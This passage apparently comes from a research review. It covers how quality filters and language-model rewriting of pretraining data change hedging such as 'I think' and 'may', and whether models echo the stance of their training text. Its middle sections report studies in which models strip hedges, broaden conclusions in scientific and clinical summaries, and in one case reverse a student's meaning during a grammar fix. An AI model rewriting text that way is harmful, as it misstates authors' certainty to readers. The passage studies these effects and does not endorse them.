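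Mixing two separately filtered collections averages the filters' effects instead. Ben Allal and colleagues found that a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM worked well for their model. With the same invented ratios and documents of equal length, the hedged share of that mixture would be 0.6 × 14.3% + 0.4 × 27.3%, or 19.5%. A developer could use two filters that each change hedging considerably and end up with almost no change in the overall hedged share.

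Some developers now repeat good documents instead of only discarding bad ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes sorting documents into twenty tiers by quality and setting how often each tier appears in training. The formula still applies if *h* and *p* are the average number of times hedged and plain documents appear. If hedged documents appear once on average and plain ones one and a half times, the hedged share again falls from 20% to 14.3%, even if every document remains in the collection.

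The Beam developers tested DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers, which they call "widely used", then trained two of their own that did better on all three of their evaluations. They used the public classifiers mainly for comparison, so predictions about hedging based on those classifiers may not apply to Beam's final selection.

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended the public classifiers beyond English in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They used a language model to translate a sample of pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with both classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. The new versions could pick up any preference about stance from the English classifiers, even for languages whose speakers express doubt differently. Translation could also distort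 how that preference affects the scores. They told the translating model to preserve each page's style, but if it dropped or strengthened a hedge, the classifiers would have scored the changed wording instead of the original.

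## What audits of filtered web text have found

No published study appears to have counted hedges in a web collection before and after a quality filter. Researchers have audited filters for other effects, such as which formats, topics and dialects they remove. Their results help show whether a filter keeps the kinds of pages where people hedge, but are only indirect evidence about the hedges themselves.

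One of these audits used a method that would also work for hedges. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) ran seven filters over samples of about 100,000 web pages each and measured how much text mentioning named people was removed. A filter that selected for resemblance to Wikipedia removed 11% to 17% of this text, depending on the people's gender and origin, and one that selected for resemblance to pages linked from Reddit removed 33% to 45%. Both removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, while a list of banned words removed mentions of women more often. An audit of one filter is therefore weak evidence about another. Secrecy also limits audits. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, whose reports mention no strategy for removing harmful text.

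Counting hedges directly would not be difficult. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) released a large web collection with a format label for each page, and anyone can score its pages with the public classifiers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give rules for matching their lists of hedges and boosters, such as ignoring a marker when "not" or "never" appears within the three words before it. The rules would need some changes for web pages. They make no exception for quotations, which are rare in the model-written explanations they were meant for but common in news articles and comment threads. The hedge list also includes "may", so a count that ignored capitalization would treat the month of May as a hedge.

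### Formats before and after filtering

Wettig and colleagues sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, such as health and politics, and 24 formats, such as comment sections and academic writing. Format is close to register, since it reflects a page's style, purpose and origin. They used a large language model to label about 100,000 pages, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce those labels. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the two models' format labels matched 92% of the time.

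They then filtered the collection separately with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with DCLM's. Each time, they kept the highest-scoring pages, about 30 billion tokens or 15% of the text. The table shows the share of the text that some of the formats made up.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
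| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Audio transcript | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Q&A forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter reduced the share of audio transcripts (such as interviews, podcasts, court hearings and films) by about a third, while DCLM's filter doubled it. Comment sections and personal blogs also became rarer under one filter and more common under the other. Quality filters therefore do not always make these conversational formats rarer in training text.

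Since each filter kept about 15% of all text, the shares can also be used to calculate how much of each format survived. FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 63% of the text in knowledge articles, which are neutral, Wikipedia-like pages, but 8% of the text in comment sections. DCLM's filter kept 29% and 22%, respectively. If comments contain more personal hedges than knowledge articles, FineWeb-Edu's filter discards more of those hedges than DCLM's does.

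Both filters also removed most product pages, which probably contain few hedges because sellers want to sound sure of what they sell. Removing these pages would make hedges more frequent in the remaining text. *AboutMe* (2024) found a similar preference in an older kind of filter, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and other selected web pages. Sites about news, film and writing tended to score higher than sites about cleaning, beauty, insurance and property.

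The column of shares before filtering covers only the 200 billion tokens that remained after Wettig and colleagues applied layout rules to an initial 1.64 trillion and removed duplicates. In the experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, the full DCLM procedure kept only 2.1% of the original text. Most text is therefore removed before a classifier scores it, and the format shares cannot show how many hedges were removed with it.

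Developers who adjust the mixture of formats directly could remove far more speech. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for two standard tests, of general knowledge and common sense. The predicted mixture contained 20.3% tutorials and 16.9% academic writing but only 0.1% audio transcripts. Combining this approach with FineWeb-Edu's filter raised average accuracy on nine tests from 54.2% to 56.2%, which gives developers who care about such tests a reason to use it.

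### An estimate of the change in hedging

The format shares, combined with the rate of hedging in each format, can give a rough estimate of how each filter changes the number of hedges. The rates below are assumed, not measured, with conversation three times as hedged as edited prose and academic writing twice as hedged as edited prose. Personal hedges are phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not sure", while other hedges include "may" and "these results suggest".

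| Group of formats | Assumed personal hedges per 1,000 words | Assumed other hedges per 1,000 words | Share before filtering | Share after FineWeb-Edu's filter | Share after DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, transcripts, Q&A forums and user reviews | 8 | 7 | 13.5% | 7.5% | 21.3% |
| Personal blogs | 5 | 5 | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Academic writing | 0.5 | 9.5 | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
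| Knowledge articles, nonfiction, news articles and tutorials | 1 | 4 | 22.8% | 42.3% | 26.9% |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 1.5 | 38.2% | 24.4% | 20.5% |

The density of hedges in the whole collection is the average of the rates, weighted by the shares:

$$D = \sum_{g} w_g r_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of text in group *g* and $r_g$ is the number of hedges per thousand words in that group. Before filtering, the density of all hedges is

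$$D = 0.135 \times 15 + 0.229 \times 10 + 0.027 \times 10 + 0.228 \times 5 + 0.382 \times 2 \approx 6.5$$

The same calculation gives these densities per thousand words for each filter, after a small correction because the published shares do not add up to exactly 100%.

| Kind of hedge | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 2.7 | 2.0 (down 25%) | 3.4 (up 29%) |
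| Other | 3.8 | 4.3 (up 13%) | 4.7 (up 22%) |
| All | 6.5 | 6.3 (down 3%) | 8.1 (up 25%) |

At these rates, FineWeb-Edu's filter hardly changes the total number of hedges per thousand words, but it replaces personal hedges with impersonal ones. Smaller shares of comments, transcripts and blogs remove about 1.6 hedges per thousand words, while larger shares of academic writing and edited prose add about 1.7. The total still falls slightly because of the last group. DCLM's filter increases both kinds of hedge because it favours conversational formats and removes even more product pages.

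The result for FineWeb-Edu depends heavily on how common hedges are in academic writing. If academic writing contained 5 hedges per thousand words instead of 10, the filter would reduce hedging by 8%. If it contained 15, the filter would increase hedging by 3%. The result for DCLM varies much less, and hedging would rise by between 23% and 26% in both cases.

The assumption about conversation matters even more. If conversation, blogs and edited prose all contained 5 hedges per thousand words, and the other rates stayed the same, hedging would rise by 19% under FineWeb-Edu's filter and by 16% under DCLM's, mainly because both discard so many product pages and similar text. The format shares therefore support a rise in hedging under DCLM's filter more firmly than any particular change under FineWeb-Edu's.

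### Selection within a format

The estimate assumes that the comments a filter keeps contain as many hedges as the comments it discards, which may be badly wrong. FineWeb-Edu's filter kept only about 8% of the text in comment sections, and that text may be mostly explanations of physics problems, with few of the arguments about films where people write "I think". DCLM's filter might also keep the comments that sound most certain. If the conversational text kept by DCLM's filter had only about half the assumed rate of hedging, the estimated 25% rise would disappear.

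To estimate how much this selection matters, Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's mixture of topics and formats but chose the pages within each combination at random. A language model trained on the copy of FineWeb-Edu's mixture achieved 84% of the filter's average gain on the nine tests. The figure for DCLM was 35%, so a much larger share of that filter's benefit came from choosing particular pages.

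Copying FineWeb-Edu's mixture reproduced only part of the filter's effect on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. On text from the unfiltered collection, the model trained on unfiltered text had a perplexity of 12.1. Copying the mixture raised this to 12.9, while the filter itself raised it to 14.7. For DCLM, the figures were 12.5 and 14.0. The 84% is therefore not the mixture's share of FineWeb-Edu's effect on style.

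The mixture thus accounted for about a third of the rise in perplexity under FineWeb-Edu's filter and a fifth under DCLM's. The rest came from differences between pages of the same topic and format. Perplexity reflects every kind of difference in wording, so these fractions don't apply directly to hedges, but they suggest that an estimate based only on formats could miss most of the change in hedging.

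The estimate also doesn't account for the change in topics. Under FineWeb-Edu's filter, science and technology grew from 4.1% of the text to 15.8%, while entertainment fell from 8.1% to 1.6%. Under DCLM's filter, science and technology grew to 8.4% and entertainment to 8.8%.

### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones.

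The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and the averages from the two other classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. FineWeb-Edu's classifier would also have admitted some pages that it had rejected in their original form. These were about 7% of the pages according to the abstract and 6% according to the detailed results. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text.

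The researchers took 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and rewriting raised the average score in every area. If style had no influence, rewriting a page without changing its content should have left its score roughly unchanged. The classifier therefore responds to style as well as educational value, although some rewrites may also have made the content clearer.

In one published example, a tea reviewer had put some chocolate chips straight into the cup, and wrote "I think" before suggesting that this was why the tea tasted sweeter towards the bottom. The rewritten version presents this guess as fact, stating that the placement of the chips "resulted in a concentration of sweetness". The score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu's filter would round up to 3, so it would keep the page.

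The missing "I think" may have contributed little to that increase, because the rewrite also added a heading, replaced "I" with "the user" and made the sentences more formal. A blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku contained "lol" but no hedge about a fact, and rewriting it still raised its score from −0.04 to 1.79. Scores can therefore rise sharply without the loss of a hedge. Formal rewriting barely changes the score of a page that already looks educational, such as a lesson about binary code that went from 4.17 to 4.15. Putting only the hedges back into the rewritten pages would show how much they affect the score.

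The preference for this style may come partly from the Llama ratings used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages using the same instructions Penedo and colleagues had given Llama. Three people rated each page, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a Llama model. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. But if Llama overrates polished text, a classifier that copied its ratings perfectly would too.

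### The text a classifier moves away from

DCLM's classifier learned from examples of good text and random web pages, so it might seem possible to predict its effect by counting hedges in the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why this could give the wrong answer. For a classifier that separates the two sets as well as possible, a page's score is

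$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ is the probability of the page among the good examples and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ is its probability on the web. A page scores highly if it is much more common among the good examples than on the web. Being common among the good examples is not enough.

An invented example shows how this affects hedging. Suppose half the good examples are casual explanations full of "I think" and half are formal explanations without it. Of 1,000 pages in a web collection, 200 are casual explanations and 10 are formal ones. Casual explanations make up 50% of the good examples and 20% of the web pages, so their score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71. Formal explanations also make up 50% of the good examples but only 1% of the web pages, so their score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or 0.98.

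The same classifier can make hedging rarer or more common, depending on the cut-off. If a developer keeps the top 1% of pages, only the 10 formal explanations remain, and "I think" disappears even though it occurs in half the good examples. Keeping the top 10% adds 90 casual explanations, which makes "I think" more common than in either the web collection or the good examples.

Nait Saada and colleagues found evidence that real classifiers behave similarly. They used five sets of good examples, including DCLM's mixture of OpenHermes and Reddit explanations, and trained language models on increasingly strict selections of web text. Stricter filtering usually improved the models' answers to school science questions. But for four of the five sets, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the good examples, so the selected pages had become less like the text they were supposed to resemble.

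To find out why, the researchers divided one set of good examples into ten parts according to the classifier's score. As filtering became stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the highest-scoring part but got much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. The filter was selecting web pages that resembled only some of the good examples, the ones least like ordinary web text. If those examples contain fewer hedges than the rest, a strict filter could reduce hedging in the text it keeps, even when the full set of good examples contains plenty of hedges.

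They also tested whether a classifier's ranking behaves like a ranking of general quality. For comparison, they made some text worse by shuffling its words. Models trained on less shuffled collections were mostly better even at predicting the more heavily shuffled ones. Ranking collections by classifier score did not produce this pattern. The researchers concluded that the scores are closely related to similarity in style or subject, which fits the results of the Wikipedia experiment.

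Their analysis applies less directly to FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier learned from ratings instead of a set of good examples. For DCLM, counting hedges in the Reddit answers and OpenHermes would not show how the filter changes the expression of doubt. Researchers would need to count hedges in the pages the filter selects at the cut-off developers actually use.

### Pronouns, opinions and dialect

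*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) comes closest to measuring how filtering affects "I think". It examined an older kind of filter, used by OpenAI for GPT-3, that favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues scored 10,000 opinion pieces from American school newspapers and used a regression to separate the effects of topic, length and pronouns. A piece containing a first- or second-person pronoun scored about 5 percentage points lower than a comparable piece without one. Third-person pronouns made no significant difference.

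"I think" contains a first-person pronoun, so a piece that uses it would tend to score lower with this filter. The penalty could therefore remove personal boosters, such as "I know" and "I am certain", along with personal hedges, but leave impersonal hedges such as "perhaps". The pieces with pronouns may also have differed from the others in ways the regression did not cover, such as how carefully the students had edited them.

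Some newer filters work line by line, as C4's punctuation rule does. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each of 328,472 lines from FineWeb as clean or describe what was wrong with it. The model generated its own descriptions, and the 50 most frequent included "personal opinion", "informal language" and "excessive informality". A filter that followed these labels strictly could delete many lines in which people say what they think.

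The finished filter seems to have done little of this. The researchers relabelled a line as clean if its description was very rare or if most lines with that description looked acceptable, which left 86% of lines clean. They then trained a smaller classifier on the results. Its highest-scoring lines included "I loved the way this shirt looked and thought it would be cool". The lowest-scoring lines were mostly copyright notices, tags and patent numbers. These examples come from the two ends of the scale, so a casual line such as "idk, maybe it's the battery" could fall somewhere in between.

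Dialect provides another test of whether filters penalise informal or spoken language. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans use. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared how 16 filters scored web pages in this variety and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language pages.

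Part of that difference may have come from length, because the African American Language pages were on average about a third shorter. Gururangan and colleagues found that doubling the length of an opinion piece raised its GPT-3 filter score by 9 points. Deas and colleagues also relied on an automatic detector they knew was inaccurate. Among texts it rated more than 90% likely to be African American Language, human readers found features of the dialect in only 23%, partly because the detector misclassified lists of rappers' names.

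The same detector classed 0.03% of documents in FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the share. Its errors make both figures uncertain, and would distort the ratio if false matches were more common in one collection than the other. If a filter does remove most of the text in a dialect, it also removes that dialect's ways of expressing doubt, which a standard list of hedges may not include.

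Deas and colleagues also scored transcripts of natural conversation, hip hop lyrics and tweets, all in African American Language. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than either the lyrics or the tweets. Carefully transcribed speech can therefore score better than informal writing, which fits the growth of audio transcripts under DCLM's filter. The comparison did not include essays by the same speakers, so it cannot show whether the filters score prose higher than speech. Deas and colleagues also note that few such transcripts are available online. For natural conversation, the choice of sources may therefore matter more than the choice of filter.

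## Rewriting documents with language models

Some developers use one language model to rewrite web pages before training another model on them. Unlike filtering, rewriting can delete a hedge and keep the claim. Suppose ten pages say a drug works and ten say it probably works. A filter that discards every hedged page leaves ten pages saying the drug works, while a model that removes every hedge leaves twenty, ten of which are firmer than their authors intended.

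### From one prompt to trillions of tokens

The practice goes back to *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024), which used a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral to paraphrase pages from C4 in four styles: simple enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, in obscure scholarly language, and as questions and answers. The model received at most 300 tokens at a time, because paraphrases of longer passages often lost information. Mixing original and rewritten text in equal amounts made pretraining about three times faster and left the original hedges intact in half of the training text.

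The prompt for the second style is for a paraphrase "in high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia" and includes no instruction to preserve qualifications.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, used nearly the same prompt on a much larger scale for the chipmaker NVIDIA. They scored web pages with three classifiers, including DCLM's, and kept each page's highest score. They rewrote the lowest-scoring pages with the Wikipedia prompt to remove noise and errors, and the highest-scoring pages with five prompts to produce more training text from good material. They left the pages in between, about 78% of the tokens, unchanged because time and computing power were limited.

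| Pages | Style of rewriting | Rewritten tokens (billions) | Length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | Wikipedia | 336.3 | 83% |
| Highest-scoring | Wikipedia | 372.9 | 83% |
| Highest-scoring | Questions and answers | 499.5 | 111% |
| Highest-scoring | Condensed passage | 157.6 | 35% |
| Highest-scoring | Extracted knowledge | 303.6 | 67% |
| Highest-scoring | List of facts | 203.2 | 45% |

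The last column only roughly shows how much the model shortened each page, because Su and colleagues also discarded some passages and outputs. They attached the questions and answers to the original passage, which probably explains the 111% figure. Rewriting produced 1.9 trillion of the collection's 6.3 trillion tokens.

None of the five prompts mentions hedges or doubt. Two include an instruction to retain "supporting evidence", which could preserve an author's grounds for a claim. But the prompt for extracting knowledge also includes an instruction to "disregard content that does not contain useful facts or knowledge". A model that followed this instruction closely could drop a remark such as "I haven't checked this", because it is neither a fact about the subject nor evidence for one.

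Transcripts are probably rewritten with these prompts too, since DCLM's classifier favours them. A prompt for Wikipedia-style prose changes a transcript much more than the cleaning that Wagner and colleagues had a language model do. Rewriting an interview as an encyclopedia passage may remove the speaker, along with phrases like "I think".

Other developers have since built on the idea. *RePro* (2025) compares its own rewriting method with two others, ReWire and ProX. ReWire rewrites pages with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. ProX trains a very small model to polish pages through editing operations instead of generating a new version.

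### One page before and after

Maini and colleagues print several pages alongside their rewritten versions. One is a turkey burger recipe that the Mistral model rewrote in the style of Wikipedia.

| Original | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "I think is really necessary" | "it is essential" | An opinion about strong seasoning became a requirement |
| "can be kind of flavorless" | "can be quite bland" | "Can be" survived, but "quite" replaced "kind of" |
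| "we need buns, clearly" | "assembled on buns" | The booster disappeared |
| "sometimes find that they get in the way" | "may overpower other flavors" | The cook's experience with tomatoes became an impersonal possibility |
| "I love this" | "a delicious addition" | The cook's taste became a property of the mayonnaise |

The rewritten recipe sounds more authoritative, mainly because the cook no longer appears in it. Counting words from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's lists could make it seem less authoritative, because the recipe lost "clearly" and gained "may".

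The model also added cooking times, such as "about 5 minutes on each side", that do not appear in the published original. Readers of the rewritten page would have no reason to trust these times less than the rest of the text.

### Broader claims in summaries of research

Most measurements of how language models change qualifications come from summaries and edits made for human readers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for conclusions that the models had broadened by turning a result about particular people into a claim about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. Changing "The drug was effective in this trial" to "The drug is effective," for example,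 removes the information that the claim rests on one trial.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When models were asked simply to summarize the abstracts, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion was 19 for the older Claude 2, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common overall. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

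When experts summarized 100 medical articles for a journal's readers, their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

A model can broaden a claim and still hedge it. One abstract reported that, among patients having hip or knee replacements, aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots than the drug enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective", which adds the hedge "suggests" but turns the result of one trial into a general claim. The rates Peters and Chin-Yee found are therefore evidence that models remove limits on claims, but not that they remove hedges.

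### Lost hedges in clinical notes

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested hedges more directly. They collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 medical conditions or findings, each attached to a phrase such as "possible", "likely" or "no evidence of". Three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) summarised the documents for another clinician and rewrote them in plain language for patients.

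With basic prompts, the models left out about half or more of the findings, along with any hedges in them. Of the findings they kept, 38% to 45% lost their hedges and became definite statements, 34% to 46% kept the original level of certainty, and 1% to 2% became more doubtful.

"Two in five" only approximates the rate at which hedges disappeared, because about a third of the phrases were confident denials, such as "no pneumonia". The software that found the phrases also made errors, and was right 82% of the time in a sample that two reviewers checked.

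The models kept the original level of certainty less often when rewriting for patients (34% to 39% of retained findings) than when summarising for clinicians (43% to 46%). The intended style can therefore matter at least as much as the length, so evidence from summaries may also apply to rephrasing, even though summaries leave things out to save space. Wikipedia-style rewriting changes the style of a page while keeping most of its length, so it could also lose many qualifications. Nemotron-CC's condensed passages, at about a third of the original length, are closer to summaries.

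Rewritten text makes up about 30% of Nemotron-CC. If rewriting removed two in five hedges and added none, and the source pages were as hedged as the rest of the collection, Nemotron-CC would contain about 12% fewer hedges than if the model had preserved them all.

### Changes in plain paraphrases

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the task closest to rephrasing for training. Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence research findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. A sixth model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. Its judgements matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did.

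Averaged over the five models, 50.6% of the paraphrased research findings changed in certainty. About 27% became more certain, slightly more than the share that became less certain. The rate of change may be unusually high because the prompt included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, which discourages models from reusing the author's hedge. The prompt for X-ray reports had no such instruction, and 24% to 38% of those sentences changed in certainty.

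Whether rewriting raises or lowers certainty depends on the model. Qwen3 8B, the closest in size to the models that Maini and Su used, made research findings more certain twice as often as less certain, counting both paraphrases and rewrites for a newspaper. Llama 3.3 70B, which ReWire uses, raised and lowered the certainty of findings about equally often, and it lowered the certainty of X-ray reports more often than it raised it. Yet it produced the largest number of broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. A model can therefore broaden claims without making them sound more certain, so developers would need to check for both.

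Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. When paraphrasing X-ray reports, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of sentences, compared with 29.1% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Instructing models to keep hedges helps only partly. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the degree of certainty, the certainty of 40.1% of paraphrased findings still changed, but increases and decreases were about equally common. When Du and colleagues told models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the share of retained findings that became definite fell to 24–29% in summaries and 34–40% in versions for patients. Some prompts for other purposes already include such an instruction. For example, a prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) for explaining research to the public specifies "may be associated with" rather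 than "causes". A developer could easily add a similar line to a rephrasing prompt.

### Pages that models have already edited

People increasingly use language models to edit what they publish, so some web pages have lost hedges before a developer downloads and rewrites them. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A Claude Haiku model, asked only to correct the grammar, dropped "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

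Hedges have also become rarer in abstracts from machine-learning conferences. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words after language models came into wide use, a drop of 22.8%. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. Editing by language models might produce this pattern, but the field's topics and writing habits also changed over the same period, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

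Repeated rewriting can make the effect larger. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased X-ray reports, 20% of sentences were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. For research findings, most of the change came in the first round.

### Hedges that rewriting adds

Rewriting can also make text more cautious. In one example from Belem and colleagues, a study had "shown" that raising crop yields saves more land when combined with other measures, but the rewritten sentence began "The results suggest that". Across paraphrases and newspaper rewrites, models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the findings that were originally most certain.

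Heavy use of a language model can also make people's writing less likely to take a position. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a model increased the number of essays that took neither side by nearly 70%. Taking no side is different from hedging a claim, but it could also make training text less opinionated.

Developers can also prompt a language model to add hedges. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to remove any expressions of uncertainty from a sentence and insert hedges from a list to convey a chosen level of confidence. The new hedges could be more informative than the old ones if the chosen level reflected how likely the claim was to be true, but not if they were stock phrases inserted for style.

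Even a low rate of added hedges can hide a large loss, because most sentences have no hedge to lose. Let *s* be the share of sentences that are hedged, *d* the share of those that lose their hedge, and *a* the share of plain sentences that gain one. After rewriting, the hedged share is

$$s' = s(1 - d) + (1 - s)a$$

If 10 of every 100 sentences are hedged and a rewriting model removes the hedges from 4 of them, it needs to hedge only 4 of the 90 plain sentences to restore the total. Counting hedged sentences would then show no change, but eight sentences would misstate how certain the authors were. A model trained on the rewritten text would therefore see hedges that match the authors' doubts less closely.

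## Whether models echo the stance of their training text

Changing how often hedges appear in training text affects a model's answers only if the model learns its use of hedges from that text. Researchers have looked for this link by counting hedges in large text collections and comparing the counts with what models write or how they respond to the same phrases.

### Markers inserted after questions

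*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), an early study, tested how models respond to markers rather than how often they produce them. It put 50 expressions between a trivia question and its answer. For example, a model might have to complete "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's" after the question "What is the capital of France?"

The main test used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and four sets of questions. Changing only the phrase that introduced the answer could change accuracy by more than 80 percentage points. On 53 questions about capital cities, GPT-3 was right 14% of the time after "We realize it's" and 100% of the time after "Allegedly it's". Across all four sets, it was right 47% of the time after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. Most of that gap came from verbs such as "know" and "realize", which treat the claim as already established.

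Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five other models with one of the question sets. All but the least accurate model were right more often after hedges than after boosters. GPT-4 was right 82.2% of the time after hedges and 79.3% after boosters, a gap of 2.9 points. On the same questions, GPT-3 was right 46.8% and 39.2% of the time, a gap of 7.6 points.

Adding a hedge to a question did not usually raise GPT-3's score. The model scored 63% on that set with no marker, and only one of the 50 expressions, "Online says it's", produced a higher score. The finding is therefore mostly that boosters lowered the score more than hedges did.

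### Where the same phrases occur in The Pile

To explain the result, Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in the Stack Exchange part of The Pile, the public training collection described earlier. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites. The table gives the phrase counts per million words and shows the most common phrase in each group separately.

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
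|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| Four other hedges, such as "it could be" | 60.1 | 133.5 |
| All hedges | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| Six other boosters, such as "I'm sure" | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| All boosters | 279.6 | 103.7 |

In equal amounts of question and answer text, about 66% of the hedges and 27% of the boosters would be in answers. If "I know" mostly appears where somebody is describing a problem, and "I think" where somebody is solving one, a language model is likely to continue the first with more about the problem and the second with a solution. A model that had learned these associations could give worse answers after a booster, even though a confident person is more likely to be right.

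Phrases like "I'm sure" and "I think" often have little to do with certainty about a fact. In a sample of posts, people asking questions wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error" to admit that they were missing something. People answering wrote "I think you meant to write" to correct somebody politely.

The counts support this explanation for "know" better than for boosters in general. When "I know" is excluded, boosters are equally common in questions and answers, and "it must be" is nearly twice as common in answers. GPT-3 also did badly after "I'm certain it's", a phrase too rare on these sites to have had much effect on the model. It is also unclear whether GPT-3 was trained on these posts, because The Pile is only a stand-in for OpenAI's training data.

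Percentages are more convincing evidence of imitation. Zhou and colleagues also tried expressions such as "I'm 90% sure it's". Accuracy usually peaked when the percentage was between 70% and 90%, then fell at 100%. Of the 100 uses of "100%" they read in The Pile, only three expressed complete certainty, while 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Training on such text would give a model little basis for predicting a correct answer after "100%".

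### Marker frequencies in corpora and answers

Ulmer and colleagues compared the markers in human text with those in models' own answers. The human text consisted of 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers from arXiv, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg. They asked 100 questions in each of several subject areas to six commercial models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R+, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium.

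They then checked whether the markers that were most frequent in each corpus were also the most frequent in the answers, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It compares two rankings by looking at every pair of items:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of items, *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Suppose a corpus uses "may" most often, then "probably", then "perhaps", while a model uses "may" most often, then "perhaps", then "probably". Both rankings put "may" before the other two words, but they put "probably" and "perhaps" in opposite orders. *C* is therefore 2 and *D* is 1, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

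The correlations between models and corpora ranged from 0.33 to 0.53. If no markers are tied, this means the two rankings agreed on about 67% to 77% of pairs of markers, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The correlations were weaker for percentages such as "90%", ranging from 0.06 to 0.47.

### Other explanations for the correlation

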